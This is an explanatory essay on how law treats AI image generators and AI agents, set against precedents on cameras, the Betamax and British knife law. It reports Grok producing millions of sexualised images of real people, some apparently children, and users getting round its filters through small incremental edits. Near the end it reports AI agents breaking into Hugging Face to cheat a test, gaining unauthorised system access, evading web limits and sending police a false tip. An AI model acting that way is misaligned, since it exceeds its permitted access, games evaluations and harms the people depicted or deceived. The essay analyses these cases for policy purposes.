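A printing press copies pages that somebody has already written, but a camera makes new pictures, and it can put people in them against their will. Unlike the English Crown, which had limited printing presses, American lawmakers never limited who could own a camera. They and the courts argued instead about who owns a photograph, what the person in it can object to and, once home video recorders appeared, whether the maker of a copying machine is liable for what customers do with it. AI image generators have reopened all of these arguments, and lawyers still cite the old cases.

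### Who made the picture

In January 1882 Oscar Wilde, on a lecture tour of the United States, sat for the New York portrait photographer Napoleon Sarony. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed 85,000 copies of one portrait without permission, and Sarony sued. The company argued that a photograph has no author because it mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the lens. The US Constitution allows copyright only for authors.

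In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884) the Supreme Court ruled for Sarony. It defined an author as the person to whom a work owes its origin, and noted that Sarony had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and lighting, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The justices left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such arrangements, would qualify for copyright. Later courts interpreted the requirement broadly, and almost any snapshot now qualifies.

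Jason Allen wants copyright in a picture he made with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts to make it. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. He sued in 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* records that he has compared using AI to using a camera, while the Office says he is claiming creative expression that Midjourney produced.

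The Office had set out its general position in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. People keep the rights in what they contribute, such as a drawing they feed into the system, a creative arrangement of generated images, or edits by hand. But the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output of the systems now available. One of its examples was a long prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe over the Sunday newspaper. The system chose the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a stray human hand. The Office likened rewriting a prompt to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more results to pick from but no more control over any of them.

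A photographer has a different kind of control. She sees the scene before she presses the shutter, and she can step to the left or wait for a cloud to pass, knowing roughly how each change will affect the picture. The camera then records the light that reaches it. Someone who types "stormy light" leaves those choices to the model, which produces one of the thousands of pictures that would fit the words.

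Allen still has a case. Historians of photography say that Sarony usually left the camera to an assistant, so the Court was rewarding him for directing a scene, which is not so far from prompting. A tourist whose phone sets the focus and exposure also gets copyright with far less effort than Allen put in, but effort does not earn copyright in the United States. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory, however much work its compilers had done. The tourist chose where to stand and when to press the button, and the photograph shows those choices. Allen therefore has a fair claim to whatever he can show he determined himself, and a poor one to the many details he merely accepted. The 1884 judgment supports this distinction, because the Court went through Sarony's choices one by one and did not declare that all photographers are authors.

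A more extreme claim than Allen's has already failed. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture in the name of his "Creativity Machine", which he said had made it on its own. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*), and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The case left open how much a human must do. Allen's case may help to answer this, but it was still pending in late May (Faegre Drinker, 2026, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*). The Office had asked the judge in January to rule in its favour without a trial.

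Whether the user or the model makes a picture also affects who is to blame for it. If a model chooses most of a picture, its provider looks more responsible for the result, and providers facing lawsuits prefer to describe the user as the maker. But credit for a picture and blame for its harm depend on different parts of it. When someone asks a model to remove the clothes from a colleague's photograph, the model fills in nearly every detail, but the user chose to humiliate that person.

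### From the studio to the Kodak

Sarony's sitters came to his studio and knew he was photographing them. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a hand-held camera that cost $25 and came loaded with film for a hundred pictures. When the film ran out, the owner posted the camera to Eastman's factory in Rochester, New York, which developed the pictures and reloaded the camera for $10. Amateurs could now photograph strangers in the street or on the beach.

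Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, responded in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1890 with "The Right to Privacy". They complained mainly about newspapers, but the camera was important to their argument. Existing law could stop a studio photographer from selling a sitter's portrait, because he had a contract with the sitter. An English court had stopped one such photographer in 1888. But a stranger with a hand camera had no contract with the people he photographed, so Warren and Brandeis concluded that the law needed a right that held against everyone, with exceptions for matters of public interest.

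The New York courts did not accept this at first. A flour company put the portrait of Abigail Roberson, a young woman from Rochester, on some 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), the state's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three. The majority found no precedent for a right to privacy and feared a flood of lawsuits, but said that the legislature could create one. After a public outcry, the legislature did so in 1903. The new statute made it a crime to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the victim sue. It put no duty on Eastman or on anyone who only took photographs.

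That restraint was sensible for cameras. Most photographs harmed nobody, the manufacturer could not tell a welcome portrait from an unwelcome one, and an advertiser who misused a picture was easy to find. Photographers also had to be where their subjects were, a physical limit that required no law.

### Grok at New Year 2026

An image model can depict a person using only an existing photograph, or sometimes just a famous name. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, X let users reply to a photograph with an instruction to alter it, and Grok posted the result in the same thread. Many users asked it to undress women, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and some did the same with photographs of children. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini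 that Grok had made.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

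The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men and children, and people in swimwear or underwear. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. Another count found 101 images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could add further error.

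The organisation AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", as Computer Weekly reported, and that 81% of those people presented as women. The three studies differ in their dates and definitions, but all found that a very large share of what people got from Grok was sexual. None could establish whether the people shown had consented, and some users may have been altering pictures of themselves, so the totals may overstate the number of victims by an unknown amount.

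A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), came closer to measuring abuse. It sampled two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X had announced restrictions. An AI model screened the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image, and a person checked every case it flagged. In 1,526 of them, about 3%, the user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. Only 57 of those users wrote as if the picture showed themselves. This 3% cannot be compared with the earlier 65%, because it leaves out sexualised pictures that did not meet the stricter test, and the study has no data from before the restrictions.

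### Images per hour

The table uses reported counts to roughly compare Grok with other ways of making such images. The one-day count comes from The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The figures for a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request and trade fakes come from Cui, Wu and Zhang's *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). The hourly rates assume activity around the clock.

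| Producer | Images or videos | Period | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, New York Times estimate | 1.8 million | 9 days | about 8,300 |
| Grok, Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate | 3.0 million | 11 days | about 11,400 |
| Grok, one-day analysis | about 160,000 | 24 hours | 6,700 |
| Other leading sites, same day | about 1,900 | 24 hours | 79 |
| The whole 4chan board | 24,105 | 41 days | about 24 |
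| Busiest producer on that board | 780 | 41 days | about 0.8 |

No one has published good figures for editing by hand. If a skilled editor needs an hour to make a convincing fake, matching Grok's 8,300 an hour would require 8,300 editors working nonstop. At ten minutes per fake, it would require about 1,400. A photographer can take pictures quickly, but has to find a willing subject or follow an unwilling one.

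The average rate per user was low. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in late 2025. Spread over all of them, 1.8 million images in nine days comes to one image for every 46 people, or about 0.0001 per user per hour. Most of those people presumably never asked for such a picture. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, the 839 users who did ask averaged fewer than two requests in 37 days, and the nine most active averaged about 34, or roughly one a day. The true rates are higher, because the sample caught only some of each person's requests. A single user typing one request a minute could probably have outpaced any manual editor, but the images came mostly from a huge number of people who each made a few, on one company's machines.

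Police can pursue a forum's busiest producer, and Fontana and colleagues think restrictions on repeat offenders would help, since 170 people accounted for 56% of the confirmed cases. But the other 669 people appeared only once, and a change to Grok itself would reach them all.

### What the provider can see

A company that sells cameras does not know what its customers photograph, but the provider of a hosted model can refuse a request. X began to use this power on 8 January by limiting Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, X said it would no longer let people use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

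The restrictions had large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover its separate app and website, where people could make sexual images privately. In the conversations from February and March, many users got what they wanted through a series of small edits, such as an open button, a sheerer fabric or a different pose. A filter that looks for words like "naked" would miss these requests. Reuters found that Grok would still sexualise pictures of people even when the user said that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

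Filtering is harder for a general-purpose system than for a single-purpose one, because it has to allow "make the dress red" but usually refuse "make the dress transparent", and whether a request is harmful can depend on who is in the picture. A provider will therefore make some mistakes, but that does not excuse ignoring a plain statement that the person pictured has refused. xAI does not seem to have tried very hard to prevent harmful images. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

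Photography offers one precedent for such a duty. Eastman's factory developed every early Kodak customer's pictures, so for a while the camera's maker could see them. Film laboratories could see their customers' pictures for most of the twentieth century, and California eventually required them to report sexual images of children to the authorities. A company that hosts an image model is more like a film laboratory than a camera maker, and it has the advantage of seeing the request before the picture exists.

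Open-weight models remove the intermediary, as cameras that needed no photo laboratory did. Cui and colleagues traced over 42% of the still images on the 4chan board to the Stable Diffusion family and about two-thirds of the videos to Wan. People can run both at home. Regulation of such models has to rely mainly on laws against users and against the sites that host the results, much as it does for cameras.

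### Photoshop could already do this

Defenders of image generators point out that people have faked photographs since photography began, and that Photoshop has made it easier since 1990. Nobody proposed to make Adobe liable for what Photoshop's customers did. The defenders argue that if the images were possible before, the law should punish the people who make them and leave the tool alone. This argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing means.

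The added harm looks large, and much of it comes from the drop in the skill required. *X (formally Twitter) allows in-app Grok AI image manipulation*, an article in the photography magazine Capture, describes such manipulation as a niche skill until Grok made it available to everyone on X. According to Cui and colleagues, earlier face-swapping software required so much expertise that a few producers made most of the fakes, largely of female celebrities. On the 4chan board, 56% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research. Part of that rise reflects a difference between sites, because much of the earlier research covered Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that accepted only fakes of celebrities. Still, classmates and former partners have become practical targets, and 4chan requests for fakes of private individuals outnumbered those for celebrities by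 nearly three to one.

Grok also removed the gap between making a fake and publishing it. Fontana and colleagues list four steps that were once needed: get a tool, find a photograph of the target, make the fake in private, and post it somewhere. On X a single public reply did all of this, often under the victim's own photograph. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, makes the similar point that "nudify" apps have existed since at least 2017, but Grok put the tool inside a social network. Mr. Deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, after years of uploads, and Grok probably made more sexualised images than that within its first hours of heavy use.

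The Photoshop argument is stronger against a ban on all image generators. About 97% of the image conversations in the later Grok sample were not confirmed abuse, and people use the same editing tools for advertising, family pictures and jokes. The comparison fails as an argument that the company running a generator should have no duties, because that company can refuse a particular edit, while Adobe, which sold its program on a disc, could not.

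### New laws and old ones

When the images appeared, the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, already made it a US federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it gave them until May 2026 to set up the procedure, so victims could not yet invoke that deadline at New Year.

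Like New York's statute of 1903, the Act punishes what people do with a picture and does not restrict the machine that made it. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or explicit sexual content, so many of the bikini pictures fall outside it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) gives discouraging early evidence on the Act's effect. It studied three forums where people make such fakes and found that new US regulation did not suppress activity there. The paper came out in February, before the 48-hour removal rule applied, so it can't show whether that rule helps.

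That rule has promise because platforms already respond quickly to copyright complaints. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported fake intimate images to X. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity but quickly removed those reported as copyright infringement. For a while, photographers therefore had a better remedy than the people they photographed. The 48-hour rule gives the person pictured something closer to the copyright owner's procedure.

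European regulators have started instead with the platform's duty to foresee harm. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the service blocked. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed a separate fault in its age checks for pornography, but it had still not issued a provisional finding. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* adds that Ofcom cannot investigate Grok's standalone service for producing illegal images, because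 the Online Safety Act does not cover that.

The European Commission opened its own case early in the year under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, read the three annual risk reports that X had filed and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026, when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will achieve much while regulators leave the existing ones unenforced. Her doubt is reasonable here, since illegal images of children are among the clearest violations a regulator can face. A ban on nudification tools could still cover the private apps that a law about platforms does not.

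Outsiders can check very little of this. Fontana and colleagues applied to X in late 2025 for the data access that the Digital Services Act gives researchers, and X refused. They collected the conversations through accounts that probably broke X's rules.

### The Betamax and the maker's liability

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because its owners were copying the studios' programmes. Sony copied nothing itself, so the studios relied on secondary liability, which makes one party answer for another's wrong. The case reached the Supreme Court, which had to consider whether the maker of a machine should pay for its customers' wrongs.

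In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law and held that a company selling copying equipment is not liable for its customers' infringement if the product is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax video recorder qualified because most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the Court considered fair use, and many broadcasters did not object. The majority stressed that Sony's contact with its customers ended at the sale. If Sony had lost, copyright owners could have decided whether the public got video recorders at all. Congress later gave gun makers broader protection by statute.

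The film studios returned to the Court in 2005 with a case against Grokster, whose software let people swap files directly. Nearly nine-tenths of the available files were copyrighted, but the software also had lawful uses. The justices held unanimously that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable, whatever else the product can do. They pointed to evidence that Grokster and its co-defendant had tried to attract former users of Napster, a service the courts had stopped, had built no filters for infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The lack of filters would not have been enough without other signs of intent.

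Cox Communications, an internet provider, tested the limits of that rule. Record companies sued it in 2018 for ignoring over 163,000 notices about subscribers who were downloading music illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed what remained of the verdict. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for that purpose. Plaintiffs can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Knowing that particular customers infringe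 is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but wanted to keep other routes to liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

A general-purpose AI model has more lawful uses than a video recorder ever did, which protects its maker under both *Sony* and *Cox*. Midjourney has already cited *Cox* in a case brought by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios accuse Midjourney of misreading the ruling, which they say still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement.

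Unlike Sony and Cox, Midjourney may be making the copies itself. Sony's Betamax recorded whatever was on the screen, and Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen. An image generator runs on the company's own computers and may produce a film character in a scene that no studio ever drew. A federal appeals court in New York considered a similar question in 2008, in a case about a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision offered to customers but kept on its own premises. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier, and distinguished this from asking an employee to do the copying, since an employee decides whether to comply and a machine carries out the command automatically. Image generators fall between the two, because they are machines that their developers train to refuse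 some requests.

*Sony*'s reasoning still applies to a developer that releases an open-weight model. The developer's contact with users ends at the download, it cannot tell which of them will misuse the model, and heavy liability could make the model unavailable to everyone. The reasoning applies much less well to a hosted service. A court or legislature can hold the provider liable for fulfilling requests it should have refused, without depriving anyone of the lawful uses. The judges in 1984 did not have that option. *Cox* is a harder obstacle to such liability, because an internet provider also has a continuing relationship with its customers. But Cox could act only by cutting off a whole household's connection, while an image service can refuse one request and fulfill the next.

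These copyright rules do not decide who is liable for an intimate fake. But the idea behind *Grokster* would suit a law on such fakes, because it bases liability on what a company encouraged. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for its video generator, and the company's owner posted a picture of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it just as the requests increased sharply. A court looking for encouragement would at least want to see the staff's messages to each other from that week.

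## Knives: laws on carrying and selling since the 1950s, and AI that acts by itself

A knife's maker loses contact with it once it is sold, as Sony did with the Betamax, and cannot tell which buyers will misuse it. Almost every household owns several knives. Britain regulates knives more heavily than most countries, but its lawmakers have never tried to stop adults from owning ordinary ones. Its laws restrict where people may carry knives, who may buy them, and a few designs.

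British knife law does more than punish misuse, and people who call AI "just a tool" are usually thinking of something like a kitchen knife. The comparison also assumes that a tool does only what its user makes it do, which is less and less true of AI.

### Carrying, selling and a few designs

The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 made it an offence to have an offensive weapon in a public place without lawful authority or a reasonable excuse. An object counted if it was made to cause injury, like a knuckleduster, adapted to cause injury, like a deliberately broken bottle, or carried with the intention of causing injury. A kitchen knife could fall only into the last category, so the prosecutor had to prove that the person carrying it intended to injure someone.

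Six years later, Parliament banned making, selling, lending or giving away one type of knife, the flick knife, whose blade springs out at the press of a button. Newspapers had linked flick knives with teenage gangs before the ban, which came in the Restriction of Offensive Weapons Act 1959. The US Congress had already responded to the same fear with the Switchblade Act of 1958, which barred the knives from trade between states but left ownership to state law. The US act also let a person with only one arm carry one with a blade of up to three inches, since other pocketknives are hard to open with one hand.

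The Criminal Justice Act 1988 removed the need to prove intention. Carrying a blade or sharp point in public is now an offence unless the carrier can show a good reason, such as a chef's journey to work, religious duty or national costume. Folding pocketknives with a cutting edge of three inches or less are exempt. The Act also lets ministers list weapons that nobody may make, sell or import. The list covered 22 types, including knuckledusters, curved swords and truncheons, according to *Offensive Weapons*, a Home Office minister's answer to Parliament (Hanson, 2026). Ministers had added "zombie-style" knives and machetes, which have long blades with features such as serrations or extra points, in September 2024, and ninja swords in August 2025. Another amending order, the *Criminal Justice Act 1988 (Offensive Weapons) (Amendment) (England and Wales) Order 2026*, went before Parliament in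 summer 2026.

The Knives Act 1997 made it an offence to market a knife as suitable for combat, so a shop may sell a knife under one description but not another. (The US Supreme Court later reasoned similarly about how Grokster promoted its file-swapping software.) Shops may not sell knives to anyone under 18; the limit was 16 until 2007.

Online shopping weakened the age limit because sellers could not see their customers. The Offensive Weapons Act 2019 restricted deliveries of bladed products to homes and to people under 18. The Act also made it an offence to keep a flick knife or a listed weapon at home, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Offensive Weapons, Knife Crime Practical Guidance*. Teenagers still got round the checks. In 2022 two of them murdered sixteen-year-old Ronan Kanda in Wolverhampton with a sword that one of them had bought online using his own mother's identity.

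The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* followed. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Knives* describes a two-step check for online sales, in which buyers prove their age when they order and again on delivery, and the courier may hand the parcel only to the person who ordered it. In a Lords debate that Westminster Brief reproduces, the government said it wanted to stop couriers from leaving knives on doorsteps or with neighbours. The bill also proposed up to four years in prison for anyone who has a knife, even at home, with intent to use it for unlawful violence.

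The government went further in November 2026, when the Home Office's *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* (2026) announced that businesses and private individuals will need a licence to sell knives. Turley (2026), in *The Sweeney Todd Law*, recalls that American gun advocates used to ask "why not ban knives?" to make gun control look absurd, and thinks Britain has now made the question a serious one. But the scheme applies only to sellers, so a cook will not need a licence to own or use a knife.

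### Which knives kill

In the year to March 2025, killers in England and Wales used a knife or other sharp instrument in 205 of 522 homicides, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). They used a kitchen knife, the most common type, in 95 of the 205. The 2021 census counted 24.8 million households, so there was roughly one kitchen-knife killing for every 260,000 households.

Bans on particular designs cannot do much about kitchen knives. The BBC's *Majority of teen homicide victims killed by blade, says ONS* breaks down the 262 knife killings of the previous year: 42% involved a kitchen knife, 17% an unidentified sharp instrument, 7% a machete and 5% a combat or military-style knife. A ban that removed every machete and combat-style knife would have prevented about 31 of those deaths, assuming none of the killers used another weapon instead. The real bans cover only some of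 these blades, and a killer who cannot buy one can still use a kitchen knife.

Knife killings have fallen since the zombie-knife ban, but the figures don't show whether the ban is the reason. Killings with kitchen knives fell by 11% in the year to March 2025, from 107 to 95, while those with all other sharp instruments fell by 29%, from 154 to 110. A successful ban on certain designs would produce that pattern, but so would a drop in street violence among the young, whatever the weapon, and the number of teenagers who died from sharp instruments fell from 54 to 22. The ban was also in force for only half of that year. V2 Radio's *Knife crime in England and Wales drops by 10%, data shows* reports a further fall, to 172 knife homicides in the calendar year 2025, the fewest since comparable records began in 2010/11, but knife crime in general fell too. Over the past decade, as ministers added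 several designs to the list of banned weapons, the share of homicides involving a sharp instrument moved between 37% and 46%.

Sales rules have a different weakness, which is foreign suppliers. Stephen Clayman, the police commander who led an official review of online knife sales, expected quick results in the British market but warned that foreign sellers might take a larger share of it. Foreign suppliers are also a problem for AI rules, and their software does not have to pass through customs.

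Of Britain's knife laws, the 1988 rule on carrying best suits an object with many uses. It covers kitchen knives, which the bans on particular designs miss, and it doesn't get in the way of cooks because it depends on where someone has the knife and why. The AI equivalent of a design ban is a ban on a special-purpose product, such as the EU's ban on nudification tools. Such a ban may be worth having, but a general-purpose model can be used to do some of the same harm and, like a kitchen knife, has too many other uses to ban.

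### Are tools neutral?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the idea behind the knife comparison in a 2014 essay named after the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". Pitt holds that only people have values, which they act on when they design, buy or use something. He challenges anyone who disagrees to find the value in the object. An inspector could list every part of a bridge, and its height, without finding a purpose. Many people with different aims also contribute to any large design, so it is hard to say whose values the object would hold.

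Pitt was partly answering Langdon Winner, a political theorist whose 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" argued that designs favour some uses and some people. Winner's best-known example was the low overpasses that Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. Buses could not pass under them, which made it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers to reach the beaches. Historians have since questioned the story, partly because buses were not allowed on the parkways anyway. Winner's tomato harvester is a stronger example because it does not depend on a hidden motive. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

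British law accommodates both views. Under the 1953 Act, whether a kitchen knife counts as an offensive weapon depends on the carrier's intention, which is what Pitt would look at. A flick knife counts because of its design. Lawmakers thought that a blade that springs open in one hand was better suited to attacking people than to everyday tasks, and accepted that the law would inconvenience some harmless users.

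Pitt's view does not excuse manufacturers, though people often use the slogan to do so. If values belong to people, they belong to designers too. A cutler's choice of steel rarely affects whether the owner stabs someone. An AI developer chooses what a model will refuse, how persistently it pursues a goal, and whether it stops to ask before doing something drastic. These choices affect what happens after the user makes a request, so even someone who thinks all tools are neutral has a reason to examine what the developer did.

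### The Pope's exception

Pope Francis compared AI with a knife when he addressed G7 leaders in June 2024. In *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), he called AI "above all else a tool" and said that its benefits or harm would depend on its use. He said that our ancestors sharpened flint knives and used them both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other.

Francis then said the comparison was limited, because the person holding a knife controls it and alone determines whether it does good. AI can adapt by itself to its task and, "if designed this way", can reach the goal through choices that its user did not make. He said a machine can choose among options by fixed criteria or statistics, but deciding requires practical wisdom, which he attributed only to people. He asked governments to preserve human control over what AI programs choose, and to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

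Later in the address he said that "no innovation is neutral", because every technology arranges power by enabling some people to act and preventing others from acting. This is close to Winner's position and in tension with the address's opening remark that everything depends on use. He also predicted that neither users nor programmers would fully control advanced AI, partly because programs would soon communicate with one another to improve their performance.

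The phrase "if designed this way" is the most useful part of the argument for a lawmaker. A knife maker cannot make a knife that chooses how to reach a goal. If an AI system does this, its developer either built it to or at least released it knowing that it might. Francis's exception therefore weakens the case for leaving makers alone, though how far it applies depends on how much today's systems really choose for themselves.

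### What METR's hours measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the most widely used measure of the work people can hand over to an agent. It times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and calculates each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of a little over two hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were still improving fast at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

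METR explains that this number measures the difficulty of a task, in human working time, and not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Still, a task that would take a person 16 hours involves many small choices, such as which files to open, what to try after a failure and when to give up. A user who describes such a task in a paragraph leaves nearly all of these choices to the agent, and may have only a few hours to notice a bad one.

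METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

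These gaps are a good reason to doubt forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. They are weaker evidence that an agent is like a knife, because an agent that fails at a long task has still taken many steps that nobody specified. An agent with poor judgement is also more likely to take a step that hurts someone.

### Acts that nobody ordered

AI companies reported several such steps in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, writes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, which surprised the people who had built them. The same month, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's strongest models had gained unauthorised access to real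 systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

In October Anthropic described a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, or got round limits on their own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that one model sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, hinting that it had seen someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic has since restricted its models' internet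 access during testing.

Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. According to IANS, the cases still led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems.

The companies chose which cases to publish and did not say how many thousands of runs were uneventful, so nobody can work out a rate from them. Most of the cases happened during tests, some of which deliberately push models to attack computer systems, and the harm was small. But Francis claimed only that, to reach a goal, AI can make choices independent of its user, and a few clear cases are enough to show that.

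At Hugging Face, the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them, a good test result, by a method that people had not chosen and would have forbidden. A defender of the knife comparison might call such events accidents, like a knife slipping, but a slipping knife does not move toward the cook's goal. The Anthropic cases from July are weaker evidence, because human carelessness made them possible, and a court would probably look first at whoever left the connection open.

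Knife law offers a fairly good model for preventing such events. A person may keep a chef's knife in a kitchen but needs a good reason to carry it in the street. Similarly, an agent in a sealed test environment can do little harm, and the danger grows when someone connects it to the internet, a bank account or a hospital's records. A rule that closely followed the 1988 Act would require whoever makes the connection to have a good reason for each kind of access and to limit the access to what that reason requires. Police could not enforce it through street searches, but an investigator could ask for the agent's permissions and logs after an incident.

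### Agents, employees and dogs

When prevention fails, someone has to answer for the damage. Criminal law is little help when neither the user nor the developer had a guilty mind. (When the user does intend the crime, gun law is a much better guide than knife law to the maker's responsibility.) The civil law on compensation is more promising, since it has long made people pay for acts that someone or something else carried out on their behalf.

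| Model | Who pays | For what | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, such as a broker | The client, and often the broker too | Acts that the client authorised or appeared to authorise | Many harmful acts are ones that nobody authorised |
| Employee | The employer, and the employee too | Wrongs done in the course of the job | Software has no money and fears no dismissal |
| Dangerous animal | The keeper | Any damage | Somebody must decide which systems are dangerous |
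| Ordinary animal | The keeper | Damage from a dangerous trait that the keeper knew of | Keepers gain from not finding out |

American agency law does not count a computer program as an agent. The leading summary of the law treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The result can still be the same as if the program were an agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, who had received wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares from Air Canada's website chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to speak to customers, so it was easy to hold the airline to what the chatbot said. Agency rules are less useful when an AI agent does something that no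 onlooker would think its user had approved.

Employment law handles that situation better. In an English case of 1862, a London omnibus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's vehicle, despite his employer's written instructions not to. The company still had to pay because he was doing his job, though badly and against orders. Employers are not liable if a worker goes off on what a judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". The rule exists because the employer profits from the work, selects and supervises the worker, and can buy insurance. All of these reasons apply to a company that uses AI agents. Under such a rule, a company could not escape liability by showing that it had instructed the agent to obey the law.

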